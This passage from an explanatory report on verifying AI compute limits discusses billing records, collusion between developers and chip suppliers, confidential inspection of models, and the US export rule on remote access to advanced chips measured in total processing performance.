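Anthropic has a minimum commitment with Google and pays SpaceX a flat fee. Contracts like these are sensible ways to pay for capacity, but they give the supplier much less financial reason to record every hour. Many developers and cloud companies also run their largest jobs on their own machines.

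Even payment by the hour offers limited protection against collusion, because the two companies can change the price. If they record 69 million hours at $7.18 instead of 72 million at $6.88, the supplier receives the same $495 million. An inspector would have to notice a 30-cent difference in a price that large customers negotiate privately.

Whether collusion pays depends on the value of the hidden computing and the risk of punishment. In simple terms, it pays when:

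value of the hidden computing > chance of detection × combined penalties

If the hidden hours are worth $50 million more to the developer than it pays for them, and the developer and supplier would together face $1 billion in penalties, cheating is profitable if the chance of detection is below 5%. Penalizing the supplier as well as the developer therefore makes collusion harder, particularly if the supplier has other customers to lose.

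Baker and colleagues propose to separate innocent suppliers from guilty ones by requiring them to report their customers' violations. A supplier that stayed silent would look complicit. The same test could apply to a government that hosts the data centre. But a supplier with poor monitoring might stay silent because it didn't notice a violation, and this rule would treat it as an accomplice.

A supplier that competes with its customer would be less likely to help it exceed a cap, but might be more willing to overstate the customer's use. A host government could have the opposite bias if it wanted a domestic developer to succeed. Under India's subsidy, the supplier and user can both gain by inventing hours at the government's expense. Because the same kind of record can be too high in one scheme and too low in another, an inspector has to ask who benefits from each error.

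Bills and caps also use different units. A bill usually lists reserved hours, while the EU's threshold is set in arithmetic operations. The hours still put an upper limit on the arithmetic. An H100 would need 2.8 million hours to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at its full 16-bit speed, or 1.4 million hours at its full 8-bit speed. If accurate bills for all of a developer's H100 use total 1 million hours, an inspector can tell that it hasn't passed the threshold on those chips without knowing anything else about its work. For larger users, the inspector would have to know the speed of each job.

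### What an inspector has to see

Developers most want to protect their model parameters, algorithms, and training and user data. States may also want to conceal military work or the location of important data centres. Baker and colleagues think that a list of clusters is less sensitive than a record of their use, because a competitor can't build a model from the list. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they gave each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

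An inspector could check a cap on total chip-hours with just the number of chips and a reliable meter. A cap on individual training runs also requires a record of how the hours divide among jobs. The 69 million declared hours in the example are enough for 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could train one model at almost ten times the EU's threshold or 20 models that each fall below it.

Inspectors would also need access to the models to check compliance with some rules. If an agreement banned the wide release of models that help people make weapons, an inspector would have to test each model and confirm that the tested version was the one released. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare their models' parameters, training and usage data, code, and some intermediate results. No developer would give all of this to a competitor's government in readable form.

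One proposed solution is to let a great deal of information into a protected machine and very little out. The machine could use confidential computing, as a protected H100 does, or be a cluster that both sides have secured. It would run the agreed tests and return only a result such as "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a form of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, to run confidential safety tests.

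The developer may worry that secret tests will extract its data, but if it can read the tests in advance, it may find a way to pass them while still breaking the rule. Baker and colleagues would limit the size of the tests' output and what the tests can do with the model, so that the inspector can keep some questions secret without being able to copy the parameters.

Monfared and colleagues have less confidence in protected hardware. They cite successful attacks on protected processors from Intel and AMD, and recent work that broke Nvidia's confidential computing at low cost. Their own tests reveal very little about a developer's work, but an inspector can't use them to determine which model a busy chip was training.

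The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Baker and colleagues also think that today's hardware is too weak to withstand a determined state and that reliable technical checks need substantial further research. They believe inspectors could eventually verify broad rules without learning developers' secrets. This seems plausible fairly soon for a cap on total hours, because privacy-preserving billing methods can already add up meter readings without revealing each one. Rules about what a model can do will be much harder to verify, because the inspector has to work with the model itself.

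Inspection could also give governments too much power over AI. Baker and colleagues recommend exempting smaller users and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves, so that no state could shut down another's machines on its own.

### The American rule on remote access

The United States has required some of this accounting since 19 November 2026, without waiting for better technology. The requirement comes from an interim rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office.

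US rules already stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced American chips, but many rented them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies built data centres in South-East Asia to serve these customers. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stated in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing supplied over a network.

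The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres outside the United States that give restricted companies access to a large amount of computing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to such a data centre. The rule also requires a licence if a data centre starts serving these companies after receiving the chips. In that case the owner or operator may have to apply, even if it had no part in the original export.

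Data centres that already supplied restricted companies with significant computing have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Applying by that date is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

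### A limit on capacity instead of use

The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100:

989 × 16 = 15,824

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s. Nvidia's B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it has a TPP of about 36,000 and the limit is 333 chips. The EU's gigafactory tender would count 333 B200s as about 1,070 H100-equivalents, about 40% more than under the US rule.

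TPP measures computing capacity, regardless of how long the chips run. A restricted company that used 758 H100s all year at 40% of peak could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, without its data centre needing a licence. If it rented 10,000 H100s for three days, it would do about a ninth as much work but use 13 times the capacity limit. A capacity limit is easier to check because an inspector can count chips instead of metering jobs, but it restricts short jobs that use too little computing to train a very large model.

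Counting becomes difficult when customers share chips. Suppose a data centre gives two unrelated Chinese companies 500 H100s each. Neither exceeds the limit, but together they have access to 15.8 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether the operator must add these amounts together. The rule does combine capacity across "linked" data centres that share resources and balance work between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider using separate computing for restricted customers. That would simplify the account, because the operator could point to a fixed group of machines.

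The limit is low. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier American rule, which the government never enforced, would have let companies export low-volume orders more than twice that size without a licence.

### The records that data centres need

A chip supplier must find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers, and whether restricted companies own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of those checks. If no licence is needed, suppliers must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing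 Power* (2026).

If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before it delivers. Otherwise the rule presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. This helps prevent collusion because neither side can protect itself by avoiding questions, but it does less to stop a data centre and its customer from giving the supplier the same false answer.

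The checks also cover customers' customers. A licence may be needed if a permitted company rents chips and uses them to train a model for a restricted company, or provides that company with a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to information about their customers' clients. An operator may have to ask a laboratory for its clients' names, which the laboratory could reasonably consider secret.

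The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. A supplier that relies on this exception must send the bureau a monthly report listing the companies involved, their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports give the US government a partial register of where the chips are.

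The monthly reports show how many chips a supplier sent, and the customer checks show who rents them, but neither measures how much compute each customer used. Operators therefore must devise their own method for measuring TPP across all their customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises them to document that method. Two operators could use different methods and get different results for the same customers.

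Some sales to China itself require similar records. Under a January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200, exporters must give the US government a list of intended remote users in certain countries and a description of how the recipient checks its customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

These demands could be awkward for an EU gigafactory that uses American chips, because it must keep its usage logs in Europe. It could probably describe its customer checks to a supplier, but sharing the logs behind them would be harder.

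### Shares of a data centre and old accounts

An older US rule sets its threshold as a share of computing instead of a fixed quantity. According to WilmerHale, the rule applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of the centre's total computing.

The answer can depend on how the operator measures computing power. If a Chinese company rents all 1,000 B200s in a data centre that also has 1,500 H100s, it has 40% of the chips but 60% of the total processing performance (TPP).

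The bureau says that its controls have covered some of these rentals since 2023 and that companies in violation should disclose this themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale also questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, since a bill to give it power over remote access has not become law. If the bureau's view prevails, billing logs that an operator kept in 2024 could become evidence against it. Operators that expect this may keep less detailed records unless the law sets a minimum.

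Malaysia has chosen figures that are harder for an operator to leave out. Its trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The imports show roughly how many chips a data centre could have, and the power use shows roughly how heavily they were used. The government would still need the operator's customer accounts to find out who used the chips.
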